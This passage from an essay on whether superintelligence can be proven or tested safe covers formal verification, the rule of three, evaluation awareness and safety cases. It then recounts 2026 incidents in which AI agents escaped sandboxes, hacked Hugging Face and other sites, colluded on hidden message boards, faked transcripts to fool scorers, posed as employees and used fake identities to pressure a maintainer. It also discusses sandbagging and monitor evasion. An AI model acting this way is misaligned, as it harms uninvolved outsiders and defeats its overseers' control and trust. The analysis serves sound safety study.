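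Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem to show how hard such questions are, but people can sometimes answer them. Among very simple computers with a given number of internal states, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the five-state record belonged to a machine that stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved that about 40 other machines would never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the record. This is only mild encouragement, because it took decades of work to understand machines far simpler than any AI system.

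The theorem applies to a phone's calendar as much as to a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues admit that nobody has proved that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war, and that people use their phones anyway. They doubt the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They're probably right, but because of what a superintelligence could do, not because of computability theory.

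Engineers use formal verification to prove things about some software, for instance in train scheduling, but it works only on restricted kinds of program with restricted inputs. Their better argument is that it can't handle a machine useful enough to help end epidemics or poverty. Such a machine, they argue, would need a full programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This is a claim about engineering, so somebody could refute it by building a useful system and proving it safe.

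### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) is the strongest reply to the pessimists about proof. It describes a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three components. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave. A safety specification defines what counts as safe. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

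In a simple example, the world model describes a water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Water enters only through a valve, at no more than 5 litres a minute, and the valve takes up to two minutes to close. The specification is that the tank never overflows. If the controller starts to close the valve when the tank contains 90 litres, at most 10 more litres can enter, so the tank can't overflow. This proof covers every pattern of inflow within the limit, including patterns that no tester would think of. The halting problem doesn't prevent the proof, because the engineer chose a controller simple enough to check.

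Proofs are also appealing when the system is more capable than its makers, because a simple program can check a finished proof line by line, even though finding one can be extremely hard. Alfonseca and colleagues include a cartoon in which people have to take their best AI's word because they can't build anything more powerful. If that AI could write a formal proof, people could check the proof instead.

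But if somebody leaves a garden hose running into the top of the tank, the tank will overflow even though the proof is correct, because the proof assumes that water enters only through the valve. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* states that a guarantee holds with respect to the world model. How much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system, but it should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and err on the side of caution where feasible. An engineer unsure about the inflow could assume 8 litres a minute instead of 5, and close the valve at 84 litres. That leaves a little of the tank unused, whereas equivalent caution about a superintelligence might forbid almost everything its makers wanted it for.

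For a tank, the relevant effects fit on a page. If the specification is that nobody dies because of what a superintelligence does, the model has to cover human bodies, financial markets, how easily people can be persuaded, and technologies nobody has invented yet. Somebody also has to write the specification in mathematics, and Wiener's warning to make sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want applies to that too.

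Gaps in the model would also be more dangerous than they are for a tank, because a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a tank controller, would have a reason to search for anything the model left out. A gap that would otherwise cause a rare accident could become the most likely way for things to go wrong. Even the best proof leaves some chance that the model behind it is mistaken. Physicists and philosophers have included that chance in a formula for judging dangerous experiments.

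Engineers can make the problem easier by giving the system less contact with the world. If a sealed system outputs only a mathematical proof, and another program checks it before anyone reads it, the world model hardly has to include people. *On Controllability of AI* quotes a "general consensus" that nobody can keep a powerful AI confined for good, though a system that only proves theorems is easier to confine than most. Such a system is also far from what companies are trying to sell. Formal guarantees may well work for narrow systems, and perhaps for the safeguards around a broader one. For an open-ended superintelligence, the weak claim still holds, mainly because nobody knows how to prove that a model of the world includes everything important.

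### How many tests would be enough

Engineers certify many things they can't fully model, such as new medicines, by trying them and counting the failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) accepts that nobody can put an AI model in every situation it might meet, so developers have to rely on samples. They can use statistics to work out how much a sample can show.

Suppose a system fails at a fraction *p* of its tasks. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent of one another and representative of real use, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When this is very small, a perfect record would be a surprising fluke, and statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%. To find the failure rate at that line, set

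(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

and take natural logarithms of both sides:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if a system passes *n* tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 such tests the bound is about 1%, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5% of such series of tests would finish without a failure. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the system is safe.

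A failure rate of one in a million tasks would be excellent for a spam filter, but at that rate a system that carries out a billion tasks fails about a thousand times, and a single failure by a superintelligence might be catastrophic. To keep the chance of even one catastrophe in a billion tasks down to one in a million, its makers would need a failure rate of one in 10<sup>15</sup> per task. Showing that by testing alone would take about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> tests without a failure.

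Computers are fast, and a company can run many copies of a system at once, so a few million tests may be feasible. The larger problem is that the rule's conditions don't hold. Tests are often variations on a few themes. If three million tests consist of 3,000 scenarios with a thousand trivial rewordings each, and the system treats all the rewordings alike, they count as only 3,000 tests, and the bound is one in a thousand.

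The tests are also unrepresentative because, as Häggström points out, no finite amount of testing can cover the situations and requests a system will meet in use. Passing any number of tests is no evidence of what the system would do in a situation that never came up in them. Häggström adds that people have kept finding new abilities in leading models for many months after their release, at least since GPT-4's first summer, in 2023.

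Some failures can't appear in tests until the system is powerful enough for them to matter. A chess robot that behaves well while its owners can unplug it may behave differently once they can't, and tests on the weaker robot wouldn't reveal this. A realistic test of the stronger robot would have to give it a chance to take control, and if it took control, its owners couldn't try again. Developers have released a series of models without a society-wide disaster, but Häggström thinks this is mostly because the models haven't yet been capable enough to seriously challenge the testing procedures.

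### Systems that recognise a test

An AI system, unlike a drug, may be able to tell that it is being tested. Developers call this evaluation awareness. More capable models are better at spotting inconsistencies in artificial test scenarios, so a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. If a model detects a test and does what the testers seem to want, its results could make it look safer or more dangerous than it is.

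In a study published on 3 November 2026, which OpenAI relies on, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured how often AI models state in their written reasoning that someone is evaluating them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they ran six models through a safety test of whether a model respects warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, this happened in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in the tests and 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

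All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although most people would expect them to behave better when they thought someone was checking. The most likely explanation is that many of them misjudged the test's purpose. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The success rate over all attempts was 46.1%.

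Infobae adds that the researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test can help a company choose between models. But its results were off by 10 to 37 points, in either direction, which is too inaccurate to set a limit on how often a model will fail.

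Those percentages count only the cases in which a model wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that they may do so more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic, for example by building them from real internal records. It says its ways of measuring the problem are imperfect, and it intends to keep pursuing parallel lines of argument.

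Running more tests does little to help if a model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in one real case in a thousand, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see one failure in 5,000 tests and think the model is five times safer than it is. If they knew the 80% figure, they could correct for it by counting only a fifth of their tests. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, they would then need 15 million tests without a failure, instead of 3 million. But they don't know the figure, and if the model recognises every test, no number of tests will reveal the misbehaviour.

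A model might also do badly in tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and a model that hid an ability could stay below them. Business Standard reports that Anthropic considers two motives for sandbagging: reluctance to behave dishonestly or, if the model is misaligned, a desire to improve its chances of release or face less monitoring.

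Häggström concludes that this testing is largely circular and "strictly speaking, useless". The results are worth having only if the model lacks the ability and the inclination to deceive the testers, and those are among the things the tests are supposed to establish. But tests that a model fails are useful. Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that in September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty with users, and partly because it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Häggström's argument applies to tests that a capable model passes, and people would have to rely on those results before they trusted a superintelligence.

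OpenAI has responded by supplementing fixed tests with observations of how models behave during training and in real use. It also gives AI agents a great deal of computing power to search for failures, and these agents found models that exceeded their permissions or fabricated records. Such a search finds rare failures much faster than random sampling does, but it doesn't yield a failure rate, because the cases it examines aren't a representative sample. If the search finds nothing, either there was nothing to find or the searcher wasn't good enough, and the second explanation becomes more plausible as the model becomes more capable than the searcher.

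David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 and argued that current tests can't guarantee safe behaviour after release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'* reports that he also criticised OpenAI for releasing systems and then fixing problems as they turn up, which he said "guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that no single human error can cause a disaster.

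### From evidence to a safety case

Nuclear operators and airlines write a safety case, which combines every kind of evidence in one argument that others can challenge, rather than relying on a single proof or batch of tests. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie each safety case to a specific context, so a case for letting a model summarise letters doesn't cover letting it run a power station. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced systems should be able to use a safety case to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release.

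The easiest argument that a system is safe is that it isn't capable of serious harm. That was reasonable for early chatbots, but a superintelligence would be capable of serious harm by definition. Its makers would have to argue instead that it wouldn't try to do harm, or that their safeguards would stop it if it did.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. The guidelines, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, treat full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The technical part covers how well the training aligns the model, how securely the company contains it, and whether monitoring would catch misbehaviour in time.

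The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the requirements. Developers should review the training tasks, partly by hand, to avoid rewarding models for cheating. They should track how often a model recognises a test, and set limits beyond which work has to stop. They should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. If monitoring raises a serious alarm, the system should alert someone on call and be able to pause the run automatically.

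The guidelines also give employees ways to object, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site. Once the training team has written its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, which the team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

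This is much better than a list of passed tests, because a critic can see which step of the argument is weak. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how the company uses a model internally or releases it. OpenAI also acknowledges that it is hard to make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of failures in similar aircraft, while AI developers are often writing about a system that differs from its predecessors in the ways that make it dangerous.

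It is also hard to calculate how much protection several safeguards give together. Suppose training produces a model that tries to escape in one run in a hundred, containment fails against one such attempt in a hundred, and monitoring misses one escape in a hundred. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three happen is one in a million. But a model clever enough to defeat the containment may also be clever enough to avoid the monitors. If a model that tries to escape has an even chance of getting past containment and then an even chance of getting past monitoring, the overall figure is 1/100 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in 400. The two results differ only because of how capable the model is compared with its safeguards, which nobody knows for a superintelligence.

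Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines and thought that carrying them out in full would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. But he doubted that even the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. One of his worries was that listing risks and answering them one by one could miss a danger that nobody listed. He would also count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it.

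By November OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on isolating and monitoring its models. This is sensible for today's systems but less promising for superintelligence, because a more capable system is better able to defeat isolation and monitoring.

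The company has also let outsiders examine part of the argument. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to complement its own safety cases. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims. The claims are that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz thinks the organisations are well chosen but have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

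The claim that bad reasoning would be detectable may be the hardest to keep true, since it depends on models continuing to reason in ways people can follow. Two weeks later, OpenAI reported in *People must remain in control of the future* that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It proposed requiring developers to show they can still monitor their systems before they pass the first of a series of capability thresholds. It also proposed limits on how far a superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, because even a perfectly aligned one might be beyond our control.

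## Harm to outsiders while the research is still going on

Companies write safety cases mainly to decide whether to continue training a model or to release it. But an unfinished model can harm people outside the company, because developers train and test agents on computers connected, if only indirectly, to everyone else's. Unfinished models caused such harm repeatedly in 2026. None of them was a superintelligence, and most of the known damage was repairable, but the incidents are the best evidence so far of how a failure in AI research can harm people who had no part in it.

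A developer trains a model, tests what it can do, uses it for the company's own work and finally releases it, though these stages overlap. Someone could steal or leak the model at any point. Outsiders are at risk throughout, but the protections they have differ from stage to stage.

### Training with tools

An agent in training attempts huge numbers of tasks, many of which require it to run code. It runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits which programs the agent can run and whether its actions affect anything outside. For some tasks, developers also turn off the agent's internet access. Outsiders depend heavily on these barriers because nobody yet knows how the agent will behave.

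OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how such barriers failed. In May and June the company was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. Agents then left notes telling each other how to get online.

Agents also turned up on other people's websites. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied the records of a web security service and found evidence that agents had been active since at least 6 March. The agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico on 25–26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20–21 June. The researchers link at least some of this activity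 to OpenAI. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an agent was in training or being tested, so some of these cases may belong to the next stage.

Accounts differ on how serious the Australian case was. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes the hacking of a national healthcare database, and Aleinikov (2026), in *Rogue AI Agents Hacked a Government Website (2026)*, reports that OpenAI and Australia's prime minister confirmed a breach. But Cable and colleagues describe all three targets as providers of public data, so the harm was probably much smaller than if agents had read people's medical files.

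A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education database and Library and Archives Canada. Agents had also probed the websites of the White House, several federal departments and five states, sometimes against explicit rules of use. The researchers found no case in these records where an agent obtained information that wasn't already public.

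Some of the other sites were tiny. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters mention a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, Polish tech workers' personal websites, and a hobbyist site about text-editing software. Agents had apparently used these sites as message boards. According to SiliconANGLE, a moderator on a German wiki found the messages in June and began deleting them, and the agents responded by creating backup pages. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data to find out what else its agents had done.

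The people who ran these sites had nothing an AI company would want to attack. But as Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* explains, an agent may treat somebody's computer as a shortcut to finishing its task, and the harm to the owner usually doesn't count in its score. Suppose a task is worth one point and an agent can't solve it honestly. If it stops, it scores zero. If breaking into someone's server gives it a 2% chance of passing, its expected score is 0.02. A penalty of more than 0.02 for the break-in would make stopping the better choice, but the developer has to think to include one and notice the break-in.

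This matters most in training, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. When OpenAI reviewed a training run for one of its research models, it found that complex cheating had become more frequent during the run and that training had reinforced it.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

To learn the worst a model could do, testers switch off some of its safeguards and ask it to attack something. The sandbox they run it in then has to contain a system that is already trying to break into things.

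In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents exploit flaws in software and bring back a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and set them up to work alone. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files with one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

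Around 95% of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI hadn't built for release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. A safety rule that applied only to released models would have covered about one agent in twenty.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. They had found the flags by cheating, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool the program. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make that check, so the agents didn't need those clues.

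The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained some private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had found no tampering with public models, but it had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, and it advised its users to replace theirs. The agents had run with reduced safeguards, but the commercial AI models that the company's staff asked to help analyse the attack had full ones. Their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff used an openly available model instead.

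Simpler mistakes exposed outsiders to other companies' models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. In August Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's internal systems and made changes there. Meta hasn't named the company or explained the changes, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Google has also acknowledged unauthorised access by its models. All three companies blamed misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet.

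On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had also behaved in unsanctioned ways in its own cyber tests. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the institute's account of the worst case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Although nobody had told it to deceive people, the agent created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer, who had no part in the tests, must have thought several people were pressing for approval.

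Another incident began on 20 October, when about 40 agents started probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, was testing whether an impossible task would lead the agents to do things nobody had authorised. It had asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that don't exist, and had told them repeatedly never to give up. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI hasn't independently verified. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch AI noticed the agents and opened a channel through which they could write to its staff. In three hours Epoch AI received 36,411 requests and 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees.

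Trajectory Labs discovered this when it read the agents' transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. The two agreed to continue on a copy of the website, but on 23 October some agents worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one. From 26 October Epoch AI took part in further experiments knowing that the agents could reach the internet, so it was no longer quite an outsider. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data. According to Geekweek Interia's *Niewinny asystent?*, the researchers had to stop the tests.

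On 30 October WorkOS, an American technology company, discovered that an intruder had downloaded customer records in bulk. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that the intruder was ARTEX, an AI tool for finding security flaws, which a lone researcher had been testing. It took names, email addresses, phone numbers and parts of sales and support conversations. The researcher came forward and told WorkOS that it was an accident and that he had deleted the data. WorkOS and an outside firm checked his technical evidence and confirmed that his tool was responsible. The people whose details it took had dealt with a company that had no part in the test, and they had probably never heard of ARTEX.

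### Use inside the company, theft and release

A company can't isolate agents doing its everyday work as it would in a test, because a coding agent is of little use without access to code. Outsiders' safety therefore depends on limiting each agent's permissions and monitoring what it does. The company's own users are especially exposed, since it holds their data. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to external platforms. Another OpenAI agent published a secret access key while trying to obtain a different team's work. Each leak is modest, and careless employees cause similar ones, but one model may be working in thousands of places at once.

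If someone stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, the developer could not monitor the stolen copy or switch it off. The thief could also run it without any safeguard that isn't part of the model itself. After the July attack, OpenAI tried to measure the effect of such safeguards. It found that giving models the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

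None of the incidents described here involved a stolen model. But between 13 and 19 July, agents got back into OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The company reports no effect on customer data. If its own agents could do this without anyone stopping them for several days, we can't be very confident that a skilled thief would fail to steal a model.

The same measurement suggests that outsiders may be less protected from accidents before a model's release than after it. Before release, developers deliberately run models without some of the safeguards they later give customers. Release adds a different danger because anyone can then use the model, including people who intend harm. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* describes a campaign in which an unknown person removed the safeguards from DeepSeek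 Flash, a Chinese model, and used it to attack a European telecoms provider and 13 affiliated firms. The model gained access to millions of patient records and never refused a request in more than 70 sessions over two weeks.

Anna Pham, who discovered the campaign, stressed that the agent had done exactly what its operator wanted and wasn't rogue. The campaign is a small example of Nielsen's worry about machines that obey the wrong person. It also reached far more sensitive records than any of the accidents are known to have reached.

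### Causes, and who found out

The tests at Meta, Google and Anthropic were not isolated from the internet. A model told to hack a fictional company may be unable to distinguish it from a real one. Meta attributed its case to Irregular, an outside firm that builds such test networks. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) links Irregular to tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as well. When AI companies share a contractor, one mistake by that contractor can put several companies' models on the internet at the same time.

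OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got through barriers that the company had tested. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security team closed the known gaps and rebuilt the affected system, which also wiped the agents' messages. The agents were communicating again by 8 July.

Testers made things worse by setting tasks that were impossible or had never been solved. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks, or 22% of the test, accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent with an unsolvable problem has less reason to keep working on it, and an enormous budget gives it time to look for something else. Trajectory Labs made its task impossible on purpose, which is a legitimate way to study what agents do under pressure. But it didn't ask Epoch AI first, and it has since acknowledged that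 this was a mistake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*.

OpenAI already had a monitoring system that read models' written reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. The company believes its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but attacks are easier to catch in retrospect, and during its investigation OpenAI had tuned its monitors to the kinds of behaviour involved.

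Monitoring is of limited use if warnings don't reach the person who can stop the run. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp how much the agents were communicating.

The victims often discovered the harm before the developers did. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the break-in the next day. According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

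Other disclosures took much longer. Anthropic disclosed its cases about three months after the earliest one. The Australian attempt took place in June and became public in late September, when Cable and colleagues published their findings. Meta confirmed its incident only after a news site had reported it. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers kept finding websites that agents had used, beyond those already reported. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations. Reviewing so much data takes time, but website owners may not know there is anything to repair until someone tells them what happened.

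### Ordinary accidents or a warning

The number of incidents can overstate or understate the danger. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of them. According to *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), many came from tests that deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and most of the known ones did no real damage. In one set of Anthropic's tests, without the usual safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox or change the settings in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic rated every case as minor. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 incidents, possibly without harming anyone. But a low rate is no protection when agents can recruit one another. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were a small fraction of those OpenAI had launched.

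Many security specialists see these cases as ordinary engineering failures. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and missed warnings. Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber told ITPro that an agent optimises for completing its task and doesn't reliably understand limits that a human employee would take for granted. On this view, companies gave powerful software a badly chosen goal and too much access, and didn't monitor it. The remedies are familiar and include stronger isolation, fewer permissions and having someone respond to alarms.

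There is a lot of evidence that existing precautions would have prevented a great deal of harm. Three companies had left tests connected to the internet, and OpenAI hadn't switched on a monitor it already owned. There was also a hundredfold drop with ChatGPT's usual software.

The reply is that better engineering would have contained the agents but wouldn't explain why they needed containing. OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' private reasoning, found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. A few refused, including one that wrote that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical" and that it wouldn't join. Early reports had portrayed the agents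 as hardly aware of what they were doing, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The engineering remedies also depend on records that an agent may be able to falsify. Wijk and colleagues examined agents' transcripts and found that at least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with them, and about 7% succeeded in faking small parts. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, not people, and the fakes the investigators found were obvious, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of the same model had joined the attack.

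The agents that probed Epoch AI's website in October got around one restriction after another, even though the model's built-in protections were on. They obtained nothing private.

These cases show that AI research can harm outsiders when nobody intends it to. They are much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would seek power. The agents did collect credentials and administrator rights because these were useful for many purposes, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis would predict. But their tasks were about hacking, and OpenAI had trained some models to work in groups. Interest in Hugging Face faded within about a day, as runs ended and the break-in produced few clues about the scoring program. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is not what we would expect from a machine that single-mindedly protects its own goal.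 The investigation didn't cover the questions that matter most for predicting how a more capable system would behave, which are how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The incidents support the middle claim. A company that couldn't keep its present agents inside a sandbox is far from showing that it could contain a superintelligence. Several companies have already changed their procedures, and an optimist can say that developers are learning from these failures. But this approach works only while the damage can be repaired, as it can when victims are able to rebuild their servers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". She could be wrong about that, but a more capable group of agents might leave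 less evidence to learn from.

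## How physicists judged experiments that might have ended the world

Like AI developers, physicists have considered whether their work might kill everyone. They did so before they tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, and again when they built large particle colliders. Both times they relied on calculation, because a trial run would have carried the same risk.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

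In 1942, during the American bomb project, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a nuclear reaction in its surroundings. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), he feared that the heat would fuse hydrogen in air and water into helium. The energy released would cause more fusions until the reaction had consumed the atmosphere.

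Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case against a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere in a report dated 1946. They focused on nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy, but the reaction spreads only if each hot region produces energy faster than it loses it. In very hot air, electrons give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. If the air loses energy faster than the reaction produces it at every temperature, the reaction can't spread.

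Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic calculation, they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, and that all the energy would stay where it was released. Even then, the air would lose energy faster than the reactions produced it. The ratio of energy lost to energy produced, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, and was only about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees. The physicists found this "disquieting".

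No bomb they could foresee would heat enough air to that temperature. Heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius that much would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a much larger fireball, the escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off more of their energy, a process called Compton scattering.

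The report ends more cautiously. It leaves open a remote possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and warns that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres could contaminate the whole world. The last sentence, which Häggström quotes, says that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments make "further work on the subject highly desirable".

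### What they knew before the test

The Trinity test took place on 16 July 1945, so the report dated 1946 can't have reassured anyone beforehand. Häggström tells the story as though the report came first, and according to Hackaday, Teller and Konopinski published their findings about six months before the test.

The physicists had worked on the problem earlier, though. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview that Teller had given it to Konopinski there. Undefined314, a user of an online physics forum, quotes Bethe as saying in the interview that Konopinski had settled the matter in one or two papers, which showed ignition to be "incredibly impossible". One of these may have been an earlier version of the report. It seems safe to say that the physicists had done the main calculation before the test and found it convincing. It is less clear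 how much of the 1946 analysis they had by then, and Bethe, speaking from memory more than four decades later, was more certain than the report's wording.

Compton is supposed to have set a limit of about three in a million on the chance of catastrophe, above which he would have stopped the work. He does seem to have taken the danger seriously. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he called it "the ultimate catastrophe" and preferred Nazi slavery to the chance of ending mankind. The story reached the public through the novelist Pearl Buck, and the number has circulated since with little to support it. Clark (2001) repeats the number in a mailing-list post, *Re: Igniting the atmosphere ref*, but can't remember where he heard it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on controlling AI, calls the story apocryphal and gives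 the limit as 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, ten times higher.

The 1946 report compares energies and contains no probability, so it can't settle the matter. To turn a safety factor of 1.6 into a probability, someone would have to estimate how likely the inputs were to be wrong by that much.

### The colliders

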